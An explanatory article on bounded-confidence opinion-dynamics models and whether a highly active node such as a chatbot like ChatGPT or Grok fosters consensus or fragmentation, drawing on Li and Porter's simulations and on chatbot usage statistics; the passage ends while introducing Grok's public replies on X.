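# AI chatbots as high-activity nodes in opinion networks: fragmentation or consensus?

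## How do bounded-confidence models explain agreement and division?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they influence one another, and whether the group ends up agreeing. Mathematicians, physicists and social scientists have worked on it since the 1950s, mostly with models simple enough to solve on paper or run on a computer.

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT talks with a very large number of people, so it resembles an extremely active member of the group. This raises a new question for the field, because it is not obvious whether such a member draws the others together or helps divide them into camps that no longer influence each other.

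The models treat a population as a network. Each participant is a node, and an edge connects two participants who can interact. In the simplest case, the complete network, every node has an edge to every other. Each participant also has an opinion on one question, written as a number from 0 to 1. On a proposed tax, 0 might mean total opposition, 1 total support and 0.5 a position halfway between. This scale suits questions on which people can compromise. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) gives prices, tax rates and economic predictions as examples. The scale suits yes-or-no decisions less well.

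In early models, people repeatedly move toward the views of those around them and nearly always end up agreeing, so the puzzle was how disagreement could last. Robert Abelson, who worked on such models in the 1960s, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a community that splits in two. One answer is bounded confidence, the assumption that two participants influence each other only if their opinions are already close enough.

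### The Deffuant-Weisbuch rule

The best-known bounded-confidence model is the Deffuant-Weisbuch (DW) model, which grew out of a research project on European farm policy. *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000) sets it out. The model has two parameters. Two nodes influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than the confidence bound, c. The compromise parameter, m, is the share of the gap that a node closes in one interaction, and it is greater than zero and at most one half.

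At each step chance picks a pair of nodes that share an edge. Call their opinions x and y. If the distance |x − y| is less than c, both nodes move:

x becomes x + m(y − x)

y becomes y + m(x − y)

If the distance is c or more, both keep the opinions they had.

Suppose c = 0.3 and m = 0.25, and a node at 0.40 meets a node at 0.60. The gap of 0.20 is under the bound, so each node moves a quarter of the gap, or 0.05, toward the other. Their new opinions are 0.45 and 0.55. Each meeting within the bound multiplies the gap by 1 − 2m, so at m = 0.5 the two nodes reach the same opinion in one meeting. If the node at 0.40 instead meets one at 0.80, the gap of 0.40 exceeds the bound and neither opinion changes, however often the two meet.

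A third node at 0.60 can still bring that second pair within range. It first meets the node at 0.80, and the two move to 0.65 and 0.75. It then meets the node at 0.40, and those two move to 0.5875 and 0.4625. The outer nodes, now at 0.4625 and 0.75, are 0.2875 apart, so they will influence each other the next time they meet.

Deffuant and colleagues justified the bound by supposing that people whose views are too far apart "do not even bother to discuss", and they suggested lack of understanding, conflicts of interest or social pressure as reasons. *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, a preprint of Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues' article *Meet, discuss, and segregate* (2002), also interprets the bound as a person's own uncertainty, with someone who is unsure taking a wider range of views seriously. These explanations motivate an assumption, and experiments are needed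 to test whether real people have such a bound. *A bounded-confidence model of opinion dynamics with heterogeneous node-activity levels* (Li and Porter, 2023) acknowledges that most work in the field is theory with little empirical validation.

The rule keeps the population's average opinion constant for any c and any m, as *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) also notes. This can be shown without simulation. When the two lines of the rule are added, the terms in m cancel because one node gains what the other loses, and no other node moves during the step. In the worked example, the two opinions sum to 1.00 before and after the meeting. If the nodes end in agreement, they therefore agree on the average they started from. If they end in several groups, the average of the groups' positions, weighted by size, still equals that number.

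Lorenz points out that the average opinion is guaranteed to stay the same only when every node has the same bound, so that both nodes move or neither does. Suppose a node with a bound of 0.4 meets one with a bound of 0.2, and their opinions are 0.3 apart. The first node moves because the gap is within its bound, while the second stays put. This one-sided updating shifts the average toward the node that stayed. In populations with mixed bounds, the final agreement can be very far from the initial average.

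The other consequence is that groups, unlike single pairs, can permanently stop influencing each other. Let c be 0.3 again, and suppose that every node in a lower group is at 0.3 or below, every node in an upper group is at 0.7 or above, and no other nodes exist. Nodes from different groups are at least 0.4 apart, so a meeting between them changes neither opinion. A meeting inside the lower group moves both nodes to points between their old opinions, so neither can end up above 0.3. Likewise, a meeting inside the upper group can't move a node below 0.7. The gap between the groups therefore never narrows. The same argument applies to any two groups that are at least c apart, but it would fail if c could grow or if an outside influence could move a node into the gap.

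### What happens in a whole population

Researchers usually test the rule on a large, complete network, with starting opinions drawn at random and spread evenly from 0 to 1. All nodes have equal activity, meaning that each takes part in interactions as often as any other. When Weisbuch and colleagues ran this set-up with 2,000 nodes and c = 0.5, all the opinions converged on the average starting opinion. With 1,000 nodes and c = 0.2, the population split into separate groups.

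The number of large groups is roughly 1/(2c), rounded down. To explain this, Deffuant and colleagues assumed that neighbouring groups end up at least 2c apart, since each attracts everyone within c on either side, and that the outermost groups sit at least c from the ends of the scale. Then p groups need a total length of 2cp, and the scale has length 1, so p can be at most 1/(2c). This allows five groups at c = 0.1 and two at c = 0.2. The estimate was consistent with their 250 random samples, but it is only approximate. Near the values of c where the predicted number changes, the result of a given run can vary by one group by chance.

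By the rule of thumb, a population shifts from two large groups to one, and so from division to agreement, when the tolerance c reaches 0.25. In simulations the shift happens between 0.25 and 0.3, and Weisbuch and colleagues saw a single large group whenever c was above 0.3. So when everyone is equally active, a population can agree even if people are open only to views within about three tenths of the scale from their own.

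Lorenz computed the end states for an idealized, infinitely large population and found a single group only when c was 0.5 or more. Below that, two tiny groups form near the ends of the scale while nearly everyone else gathers in the centre. When c falls to a little under 0.3, the central group splits into two large ones. At still lower values, a new central group appears between them, and the pattern then repeats over shorter and shorter intervals. The tiny groups are easy to miss in simulations with few nodes, and early authors left them out of their counts as outliers. *Persuasion dynamics*, a later paper on the same model, attributed the outliers to chance, because some nodes happen to have their first meetings late, when the others have already moved out of range. Lorenz's calculation indicates that they also have a structural cause, because they appear even in an infinite population,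 where no individual node's luck can matter.

The split is surprising because the 1,000 opinions start evenly spread over the scale, so a chain of close neighbours links every node to every other. The three-node example above shows that such intermediaries can bring distant nodes together. Weisbuch and colleagues also remark on this. The population still splits because the intermediaries move too, which breaks the chain.

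Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, traced the process in a closely related model, starting from 50 evenly spaced opinions with a bound of 0.2. Nodes near 0 and 1 have neighbours on one side only, so they move inward. Opinions pile up a little way in from each end. These piles then attract nodes from the thinner regions within their reach, and nodes just below the centre begin to drift down while those just above it drift up. By the sixth round the middle had emptied and the chain had snapped. For very small c there is also an equation for the DW model, which David Neau derived. If ρ is the density of nodes at opinion x, then

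∂ρ/∂t = −(c³/2) · m(1 − m) · ∂²(ρ²)/∂x²

The minus sign makes every bump grow, because a region that happens to hold slightly more nodes than its surroundings gains nodes from them. With a plus sign, this would be a diffusion equation, like the one for ink spreading through water, and it would smooth out every bump.

The compromise parameter m matters much less. It mainly sets how long the process takes, though Lorenz's survey cites simulations in which a lower m also shrinks the tiny outlying groups, probably because slow movement leaves intermediate nodes in place for longer and gives stragglers more time to catch up. The shape of the network also matters less than one might expect, at least when c is large. Weisbuch and colleagues used a 29 by 29 square grid in which each node had edges only to its four neighbours, and at c = 0.3 they still found most nodes in agreement near 0.5, with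 a scattering of isolated nodes near the ends of the opinion range.

A few nodes with a wider bound can turn a lasting division into agreement. In another of their simulations, 192 nodes had a bound of 0.2 and 8 nodes (4% of the population) had a bound of 0.4. At first the majority formed two large groups, at about 0.35 and 0.75, as the rule of thumb predicts, while the 8 stayed near the middle, influenced by both groups. But each group shifted slightly whenever one of its members met one of the 8 within range. After about 12,000 meetings, the two groups had moved close enough to merge.

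The order of meetings can matter just as much. Lorenz reports that anyone able to choose who meets whom, and when, could force or prevent agreement over a wide range of c. The results above all assume that meetings are random and that everyone is equally likely to take part. Li and Porter instead gave nodes unequal activity levels, and their networks fragmented more.

### Three related models

Hegselmann and Krause's model (HK) keeps the bound but updates all nodes at once in every round. Each node replaces its opinion with the plain average of all opinions within c of its own, including its own. Three nodes at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 with c = 0.3 move to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 in the first round and all reach 0.60 in the second. The model can end in lasting disagreement, though it takes a smaller bound than in the DW model. In single runs with 625 nodes, 38 opinions remained at c = 0.01, two at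 0.15 and one at 0.25. Lorenz puts the threshold for agreement near 0.19. The average opinion can drift in this model unless the starting opinions are symmetric. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) concedes that he and Krause had missed how irregular the shift from division to agreement is, and that raising the bound can sometimes turn agreement back into division.

The DeGroot model, from 1974, has no confidence bound. Each person assigns fixed weights, which add up to 1, to everyone's opinions, including their own. Their new opinion is the weighted average. Two people at 0.20 and 0.80 who each put three quarters of the weight on themselves move to 0.35 and 0.65, then to 0.425 and 0.575, and continue toward 0.50. Under the DW rule with c = 0.3, they would never move. In the DeGroot model, people reach agreement however far apart they start, as long as everyone can influence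 everyone else, directly or through others, and people keep some weight on their own views. Disagreement can last only if one of these conditions fails, such as when two subgroups give each other no weight.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a permanent pull on each person toward their first opinion. A person's new opinion is g times their first opinion plus (1 − g) times the DeGroot average, where g runs from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the person never moves). This model usually ends in disagreement even when everyone is connected, because full agreement requires everyone with a pull to have started with the same opinion. Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example with four people, one of whom never moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, they begin at 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.85 and settle at about 0.60, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.75. With the same weights but no pull, all four would end at 0.75, the opinion of the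 person who ignores the others.

### Consensus, fragmentation and polarization

Consensus is an end state with one large group of nearly equal opinions. Li and Porter call a group large, or "major", if it holds more than 2% of the nodes, so a network of 500 can reach consensus even with a single hold-out. Fragmentation is an end state with two or more large groups that no longer influence each other. *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Neighborhood Effects* (Krishnagopal and Porter, 2024) instead uses "polarization" for two large groups and "fragmentation" for three or more. Li and Porter's broader usage fits the question about chatbots better because the important change is the loss of mutual influence, which already occurs with two groups.

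Disagreement can last without fragmentation. The four people in the Friedkin-Johnsen example never agree, yet three of them keep taking the others' opinions into account in every round. Their opinions stop changing because the pull of their initial opinions balances the pull of other people's. In a fragmented DW network, the groups stay apart because no influence passes between them.

The term "polarization" is better reserved for how far apart opinions are and how evenly they divide. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), reports that most researchers agree polarization is greatest when two equal groups sit at opposite ends of the scale and least when everyone holds the same opinion. There is no agreed measure for the cases in between. One candidate is the standard deviation, scaled so that its maximum is 1. An even spread of opinions then scores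 about 0.58, which the review suggests as a sensible line between consensual and polarized populations.

A DW population can fragment while its polarization, measured by the standard deviation of opinions, falls. Every successful meeting brings two opinions closer together and leaves their average unchanged, so the standard deviation can only go down. In a population that starts evenly spread, it begins at about 0.58 and never rises above that, even if the population splits into five groups that no longer influence one another. The model can therefore explain how the middle ground empties, but not how people come to hold more extreme views than anyone held at the start. To explain that, modellers add other mechanisms, such as a rule that makes distant opinions repel each other.

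Whether a population reaches consensus or fragments does not show who is right. Hegselmann (2022), in *Two-armed bandits versus Carnapian truth seekers and epistemic free riders*, stresses that people in the original model only exchange opinions and receive no signal from the external world. Later versions add such a signal. Riegler and Douven (2009), in *Extending the Hegselmann–Krause Model III*, build on models in which participants try to determine the true value of some quantity. Without a signal, a DW population can only agree on its initial average. If the opinions are estimates that initially average 0.5 and the correct value is 0.8, consensus leaves everyone with the same wrong answer.

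## Does unequal activity make a network fragment?

In the simulations described so far, everyone took part in meetings about equally often. Participation in online discussion is far less equal. By one rule of thumb, about 1% of participants write most of the contributions, 9% contribute now and then, and the other 90% only read. A Pew Research Center survey found that about 10% of US adults' Twitter accounts produced about 80% of all tweets by US adults. Li and Porter, who cite both figures, gave the nodes of a DW network unequal activity levels and compared the outcomes with those for equally active nodes.

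### How busy nodes enter the model

Each node i has a fixed weight, w_i, which stands for how sociable a person is or how often they post. To set up a meeting, the simulation first draws one node from the whole network, with probability

P(i first) = w_i / (sum of all weights)

It then draws a partner from that node's neighbours, meaning the nodes that share an edge with it:

P(j second, given i) = w_j / (sum of the weights of i's neighbours)

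The two nodes then follow the ordinary DW rule, so either both move or neither does. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight does not change the probabilities.

Each meeting is formed by two draws, so a busy node has two chances to be selected. On a complete network, a node with a share s of the total weight takes part in roughly 1 − (1 − s)² of all meetings, or about 2s when s is small.

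In the equal-weight baseline, every node has weight 1. Most earlier work on the DW model draws an edge at random instead of drawing two nodes in turn. The two procedures are equivalent when all nodes have the same degree (number of edges) but can differ otherwise, so the baseline draws two nodes in turn, as the unequal-weight cases do.

The unequal weights come from three families of probability distributions, all with a minimum weight of 1. Uniform weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and a maximum. Large weights become rare quickly in the exponential distribution but slowly in the Pareto distribution, whose heavy tail can make a few nodes enormously busier than the rest. Each family has three versions, with mean weights of about 2.9, 7.2 and 21.9. Since the minimum is always 1, a higher mean implies more inequality. The table gives the share of total weight held by the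 busiest tenth of a very large population, calculated from the distributions' formulas. With equal weights, the share would be 10%.

| Weights | Mean 2.9 ("80-10") | Mean 7.2 ("80-20") | Mean 21.9 ("90-10") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| Exponential | 25% | 30% | 32% |
| Pareto | 45% | 73% | 90% |

The label "80-10" is misleading. It was meant to describe a Pareto distribution in which 10% of nodes hold 80% of the weight, as in the Twitter survey. In a Pareto distribution, the share of nodes with a weight above x is x^(−α). The article uses an α of about 1.53, which gives the busiest 10% of nodes only 45% of the weight. An α of about 1.11 would have given them 80%. The Twitter pattern therefore lies between the "80-20" and "90-10" versions, and the "80-10" runs are the least unequal of the three.

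Li and Porter used complete networks, mostly with 500 nodes, and random networks in which each pair of 500 nodes has an edge with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. They also used two designs that split 500 nodes into blocks of 375 and 125. In the two-community design, each node has about 50 edges within its own block and very few to the other. In the core-periphery design, a core node has about 148 edges to other core nodes, while a peripheral node has about 15 edges to the core and usually none or one to other peripheral nodes. The only real network was Facebook friendships at Caltech on one day in 2005, with 762 people and 16,651 ties.

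The compromise parameter m took the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The confidence bound c ran from 0.1 to 0.9, with extra values between 0.25 and 0.4, where populations switch between division and agreement. Each network and weight distribution had ten random sets of weights, each run with ten sets of starting opinions, for a total of 100 runs per combination of c and m. Each random design had five networks, and therefore 500 runs per combination. A run ended when all groups were at least c apart and each spanned less than 0.02 of the scale. The 90-10 weights appear only on the 500-node complete network because they took so much computing time.

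Besides counting large groups, the study used two measures of how divided the end state was. Shannon entropy depends on the number of groups and their sizes. If p_r is the fraction of nodes in group r, then

H = −Σ p_r ln(p_r)

The entropy is 0 for a single group, 0.33 for a 90-10 split and 0.69 for two equal groups. Local receptiveness is the fraction of a node's neighbours whose opinions lie within c of its own, averaged over all nodes. It is about one half for two equal groups on a complete network. Li and Porter trust the entropy more, because a node with only two neighbours counts as much in the receptiveness average as a node with a hundred.

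### Slower agreement and more groups

Every kind of unequal weighting lengthened the time to reach a final state, and more unequal weighting lengthened it further. The pattern was the same when Li and Porter counted only the meetings that changed opinions, and the totals were similar on a logarithmic scale. The extra time therefore did not come only from meetings between nodes whose opinions were too far apart to influence each other.

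For a tolerance c between 0.1 and 0.4, unequal weights usually produced more large groups and higher entropy than equal weights. With Pareto weights on the complete network, the switch from two large groups to one came at a higher c than the usual 0.25 to 0.3, sometimes near 0.4. A population with a very busy minority may therefore divide at tolerances where an equally active one agrees. At c = 0.5 and above, every run on the complete network ended in consensus, whatever the weights.

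At the same mean weight, Pareto weights usually produced more groups than exponential weights, and exponential weights more than uniform ones. Within each family, a higher mean usually produced more groups, but entropy rose only slightly with the mean for uniform and exponential weights, and more for Pareto weights. Even under the mildest uniform weights, where no node has five times the weight of another, convergence took longer than with equal weights and fragmentation usually increased.

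These tendencies held on all the networks, though the number and sizes of the groups varied. Random networks with many edges behaved like the complete network. The sparsest random networks, where each node had about 50 neighbours, had fewer large groups and more tiny ones, up to nine on average. The two-community networks were similar in this respect, and Li and Porter suggest that sparseness may matter more than community structure when weights are random. The measures gave conflicting results on the core-periphery networks, which had fewer large groups than the complete network but higher entropy, because many peripheral nodes ended up in small groups.

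The Caltech network was the extreme case in Li and Porter's preprint. It tended to have fewer large groups than the artificial networks but higher entropies, with up to 78 small groups on average. Many people in it had fewer than ten friends, and people with few friends lose all influence from others once those friends' opinions move too far from their own. Fragmentation here means two or more large groups, so isolated people don't count, and entropy alone would overstate how much the Caltech network fragmented.

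To test whether population size affects the result, the preprint compares complete networks of 10 to 1,000 nodes, using equal weights and the mildest unequal ones. The average entropy stopped changing much at about 100 nodes for c = 0.1 and about 400 for c = 0.3, and heavier tails still gave more fragmentation. This supports extending the result to somewhat larger populations, but the comparison doesn't include the more extreme weights, and 1,000 nodes is small compared with a chatbot's user base.

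### Why quiet nodes lose contact

Li and Porter propose an explanation based on the paths of individual nodes. In one run with c = 0.2, m = 0.1 and Pareto-80-10 weights, the busiest nodes quickly settled into the large groups. The run also ended with two tiny groups, whose members all had very low weights. Busy nodes meet often and join a group early, while quiet nodes are more likely to have a late first meeting. A late first meeting can also leave a node isolated by chance when all nodes are equally active, but with fixed unequal weights, the same nodes are likely to meet others late throughout the run.

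This hypothesis explains the stragglers better than it explains additional large groups. Another possible cause is that a minority of very active nodes makes most of the early opinion changes. The first groups would then form around the opinions of perhaps a few dozen nodes, and a few dozen random opinions leave wider gaps on the scale than 500 do.

The timing of meetings can decide the outcome. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo start at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.60, with c = 0.3 and m = 0.1. Ben is within range of both women, but they are too far apart to influence each other. If Ana and Ben meet three times before Cleo meets anyone, the gap between them shrinks from 0.25 to 0.20, 0.16 and then 0.128, which puts Ben at 0.289. Cleo is now 0.311 away from him and out of range, so she will stay at 0.60 while Ana and Ben converge on 0.225. After only two meetings, Ben would have been at 0.305, where Cleo could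 still influence him.

If Ben alternates between Ana and Cleo, his opinion stays near 0.34 while theirs move toward it. After ten meetings, Ana and Cleo are about 0.287 apart, which is close enough for all three to influence one another. They will converge on 0.35, the average of their starting opinions.

Meetings between Ana and Cleo change nothing at this stage, so the outcome depends on which of them Ben meets more. Under the selection rule, the chance that he meets Ana three times before he meets Cleo once is 1 in 8 when all three are equally active. It rises to about 80% if Ana and Ben have weight 10 and Cleo has weight 1. The chance depends on who has the high weight as well as how high it is. If only Ana has weight 10, the chance is about 91%. If only Ben does, it stays at 1 in 8, because his extra meetings are split equally between Ana and Cleo.

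Lorenz and Urbig (2007), in *About the Power to Enforce and Prevent Consensus by Manipulating Communication Rules*, studied how the order of meetings alone affects consensus. They derived a confidence bound above which no order can prevent consensus. An organizer would need to know everyone's opinion to promote or prevent consensus as much as possible. But simpler strategies, which required people to remember only their own recent meetings, significantly raised the chance of consensus. In one version, "curious" people looked for partners whose opinions lay in the same direction as those of their previous partners.

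Timing can matter even without lasting differences in activity. Human communication often comes in bursts, with long silences between them. *Fast but multi-partisan* (2023) reports that such bursts increase the diversity of opinions in a DW model. Its starting hypothesis was that repeated exposure to the same contact can reinforce an opinion without wider peer pressure. Ana and Ben's three meetings in a row are a small example of such repeated exposure.

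### When activity depends on opinion

In Li and Porter's simulations, a node's weight was unrelated to its opinion. Alizadeh and Cioffi-Revilla, whose earlier work Li and Porter discuss, linked the two. People in their model hold opinions on two questions, and two people who are close on one question but far apart on the other can move further apart (repulsion). In some runs the most active people had extreme opinions, and in others they were moderates.

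Counterintuitively, busy moderates led to the largest number of extremists in most settings, while busy extremists often led to the smallest. This is probably because the extremists' extra meetings mostly pulled people together, while the moderates' extra meetings more often drove them apart. No pattern of activity was best for consensus in every setting. These results don't contradict the finding that random inequality usually increases fragmentation, because that finding comes from the DW model, which has no repulsion. They show that the effect of a very active participant can depend on its opinion and on how people react to views they dislike.

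Zhang and colleagues changed the update rule instead. In their model, which ran on a social network from the Chinese platform Tencent Weibo, an active user either writes a message or passes on a neighbour's. Updating is one-sided, as an active user who passes on a message moves toward its author's opinion, which doesn't change. With power-law activity, which has a heavy tail like the Pareto weights, consensus required a bound of about 0.6, compared with 0.4 for randomly distributed activity. This agrees in direction with Li and Porter's result, despite the different update rule. However, when a population with power-law activity did divide into two camps, their opinions were closer together than under the other distributions.

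### When people mostly meet those who agree with them

A network can also fragment when everyone starts meetings equally often but tends to meet similar people. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) models a social media platform that steers users toward like-minded people. The model draws the first participant at random, then chooses a partner with probability proportional to d^(−γ), where d is the distance between the two opinions and γ is the strength of the bias. For a person at 0.5, a partner at 0.6 is four times as likely as one at 0.9 when γ = 1, and sixteen times as likely when γ = 2. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary DW model.

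In populations of 500 on a complete network, with m = 0.5, the bias increased the number of groups. At c = 0.35, the unbiased population agreed, but extra groups appeared once γ reached about 1.3. At c = 0.32, they appeared before γ reached 1, and at γ = 1.6 there were close to two groups on average. Above c = 0.4, the population always ended in one group.

The bias slowed agreement even where agreement was certain. For c = 0.4, the number of meetings needed to reach agreement grew roughly like exp(γ^3.4), which implies an increase of about 140 times between γ = 0 and γ = 1.6. When two people already hold similar opinions, a meeting achieves less because there is little difference left to reduce. Sîrbu and colleagues point out that a real population may never have time to reach the consensus that the model eventually predicts.

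Pansanella, Rossetti and Milli (2022), in *From mean-field to complex topologies*, repeated the experiment on several kinds of network with 250 nodes. Up to a bias of about 1.4, a complete network, a random network with about 25 edges per node and a network with a few highly connected nodes gave much the same results. With a stronger bias, the sparser networks broke into more groups, often dozens. Some runs were unfinished when they stopped after 100,000 rounds (the original study allowed up to 10 million), so some groups might still have merged. Networks with built-in communities behaved differently and had fewer groups than the others when the bias was very strong.

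Selection by similarity and unequal activity both slow convergence and produce more groups. Li and Porter therefore conclude that modellers should check how much fragmentation arises from random differences in activity alone before attributing it to a recommendation algorithm. Similarly, if opinions became more divided after people began to use chatbots, that would not be enough to identify the chatbots' high activity as the cause.

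A newer model shows that unequal meeting rates don't always slow convergence. *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities* (Thompsky, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each edge its own weight, which changes with experience. A meeting that changes both people's opinions raises the weight from z to z + γ(1 − z), where γ is now the speed of strengthening. A meeting that changes neither opinion changes the weight to δz, where δ is at most 1. People therefore become more likely to meet those they have compromised with before. The paper proves that, with probability 1, the weight of an edge approaches 1 if its two nodes end with the same opinion and 0 if they don't. When the confidence bound was small, this adaptation sped up convergence on dense networks and slowed it on sparse ones.

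### From a busy minority to one dominant node

A chatbot used by much of a population would be a more extreme case than the ones Li and Porter set out to study. With the Pareto-80-10 weights, the busiest of 500 nodes is like a very talkative person. It typically holds 4 or 5% of the total weight and takes part in about 8 or 9% of meetings, compared with 0.4% for an average node.

The Pareto-90-10 weights come closer, with the busiest node typically holding between 12 and 16% of the weight and, in roughly one random draw in ten, more than half. The study used ten sets of weights, so one could well have included a dominant node by chance. But the published results are averaged over all ten, so they don't show the effect of such a node.

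Suppose one node, the hub, has weight 499 and each of the other 499 nodes has weight 1. The hub holds half the weight, so it is chosen first in half of all meetings. When an ordinary node is chosen first, the hub is its partner with probability 499/997, or about one half. The hub therefore takes part in about 75% of meetings, roughly 300 times as many as any other node. About 60% of an ordinary node's meetings are with the hub. Li and Porter did not examine this case, and chatbots' actual share of interactions would have to be measured.

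The trend from the Pareto weights may not hold for such a hub. The proposed mechanism relies on many busy nodes that meet one another and form groups early, but a single hub has no equally busy partner. With the Pareto-80-10 weights, about a fifth of all meetings are between two members of the busiest tenth, compared with 1% under equal weights. The three-person example also suggests that the hub's position would matter, since a busy Ben in the middle left the odds unchanged, while a busy Ana at the edge made it very likely that Cleo would lose contact.

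Assigning the weights at random also limits the result. Busy nodes in these simulations had, on average, no more edges than other nodes, whereas a popular chatbot has a tie to each of its users. Li and Porter ask what would happen if the busy nodes all belonged to one community, or if a very busy node sat at the edge of a network, but their simulations don't answer these questions.

The DW model assumes that both participants in an interaction change their opinions, which is the hardest assumption to carry over to chatbots. A busy node is therefore influenced as often as it influences others, and any consensus falls on the average starting opinion, regardless of who is most active. In a population of 500, a hub contributes 1/500 of that average, the same as everyone else. High activity can change whether people agree, but it gives a node no extra influence over what they agree on. Both conclusions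 could change if the hub influences people without changing its own opinion.

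## Do chatbots interact more often than people do?

A hypothetical hub with half of a network's total weight accounted for about 60% of everyone else's meetings. ChatGPT has far more interactions than any person, but its total traffic doesn't show whether it accounts for a comparable share of people's conversations. That also depends on how many people use it and how often. Its influence on opinions depends too on how many of the exchanges concern questions on which people disagree, since a request for a soup recipe probably couldn't change a political opinion.

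In the models' terms, a chatbot's activity is its total number of interactions, and its degree is the number of people who use it. Activity equals degree multiplied by the average number of interactions per person. Reach is the number of people who see what a node says in one interaction. A tax helpline that takes one call a week from each of 10,000 people has high activity and high degree, but a reach of one. A television presenter who gives a single talk to a million viewers has low activity and a reach of a million.

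### ChatGPT's traffic

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracked the use of ChatGPT's consumer plans from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025. By then, according to the paper's opening, as quoted in National Review, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. That is about 26 messages per user per week, or just under four a day. ChatGPT normally answers each message, so this is also roughly the number of exchanges.

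Use varies widely around the average. Harvard (2025) attributes nearly half of the 2.6 billion daily messages to adults aged 18 to 25. The gap between age groups has since narrowed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose in almost every country over the following year.

The number of users has also grown. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. This probably covers more than ChatGPT, because OpenAI's earlier figure of one billion also included its programming agent Codex, as CTV News reported. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). A monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month. Adding the two companies' figures would also count many people twice.

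OpenAI's usage reports from June and August 2026 give growth rates and percentages, but no new message total. If 1.2 billion people each sent 26 messages a week, the weekly total would be about 31 billion. The true rate may be higher, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. But that analysis left out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, and a growing service always has many newcomers, who pull the average down.

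### Compared with conversations between people

One conversation can contain several messages. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) lists two large public collections of private chatbot conversations, which average about 2.5 and 2.0 turns each. If ChatGPT conversations are similar, 26 messages a week amount to about 10 to 13 conversations.

Epidemiologists have measured how often people talk with each other, because conversation spreads infections. *Social Contacts and Mixing Patterns Relevant to the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (Mossong et al., 2008) had 7,290 people in eight European countries record their contacts in a diary for one day. A contact meant touching someone or exchanging at least three words face to face. People recorded 13.4 contacts on average, which would make about 94 a week. The diaries counted each person only once a day and left out phone calls and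 online messages, so the true number of interactions was higher.

By this rough comparison, a typical ChatGPT user has about one conversation with the chatbot for every nine with people. Many of the human contacts were presumably brief, such as a few words with a shopkeeper, but so are many exchanges with ChatGPT.

These figures give a rough idea of the weight ChatGPT would need in Li and Porter's model. In a complete network of 500 nodes, a hub with 50 times the weight of an ordinary node accounts for about a tenth of everyone else's meetings. It holds 9% of the total weight and takes part in about 17% of all meetings. That places it between the typical busiest nodes under the Pareto-80-10 and Pareto-90-10 weights. A hub with half of the total weight would greatly exaggerate ChatGPT's present share of its users' conversations.

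The weight a hub needs to account for a tenth of everyone's meetings grows with the population, from 50 among 500 people to about 70 million among 700 million. A weight of 50 in the smaller population is therefore comparable to a system that holds about 7 billion conversations a week, some 70 million times as many as one person. The number of conversations grows with the number of users even if each user's habits stay the same, so the share of a person's interactions that are with the chatbot is the better guide to how strongly it could influence that person.

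That share falls if the population includes people who don't use ChatGPT. The 700 million users of July 2025 were about 10% of the world's adults, and 1.2 billion would be about 17%. Averaged over all adults, ChatGPT would then account for less than 2% of conversations. A model of a whole country would therefore need to leave many people without an edge to the chatbot, though a model of university students might reasonably give it a large weight.

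### How much of the use concerns politics or news?

The ChatGPT study doesn't establish how many conversations concern contested opinions, because its main categories describe what people want to do. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations, and they were still the most common categories in OpenAI's August 2026 report. A question about a proposed tax could count as information-seeking, and a request for an essay against it could count as writing.

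OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also sorts messages by the user's intent, with 49% under "asking", 40% under "doing" and 11% under "expressing". Expressing covers messages in which users share views or feelings without seeking information or action. It includes play and personal reflection, while a request for advice on how to vote would fall under asking, so the 11% does not measure the share of political messages.

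Surveys about news give a better idea of how many people are exposed to chatbots on public questions. In a Reuters Institute survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, 10% of respondents used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source of news (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026). These are shares of people rather than messages, so someone who asks about the news once a week counts the same as someone who asks every hour.

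The most common use of chatbots for news is asking follow-up questions, at 42%, ahead of getting the latest news, at 35%. A third of users ask the chatbot whether a source is reliable. These uses let a chatbot interpret events, and many users rely on its interpretation. In the 27 markets where the survey asked about this, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source.

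The use of chatbots for news varies with age and political views. In the youngest age group, 17% of people use them for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. The share is 16% among people who place themselves very far to the left and 15% among those very far to the right, probably because people with strong political views tend to follow the news more closely. A model of political opinion could represent this by giving people near the ends of the scale more frequent contact with the chatbot. Under bounded confidence, however, the chatbot would influence them only if its opinion lay within their confidence range.

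### Grok, a chatbot with its own account

Most chatbot conversations are private, so calling a chatbot a "node in a network" is partly a metaphor. The description is almost literal on X, formerly Twitter, where Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account. Anyone can tag @grok in a post, and Grok replies publicly in the same thread.

Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, found that an average of 23,194 posts an hour called on Grok from mid-August to mid-November 2025, or about 3.9 million a week. The last seven days of August were unusually busy, with more than 7.1 million such posts. A marketing video that the Grok account posted on August 27, which drew more than 78 million views, may have caused the increase.

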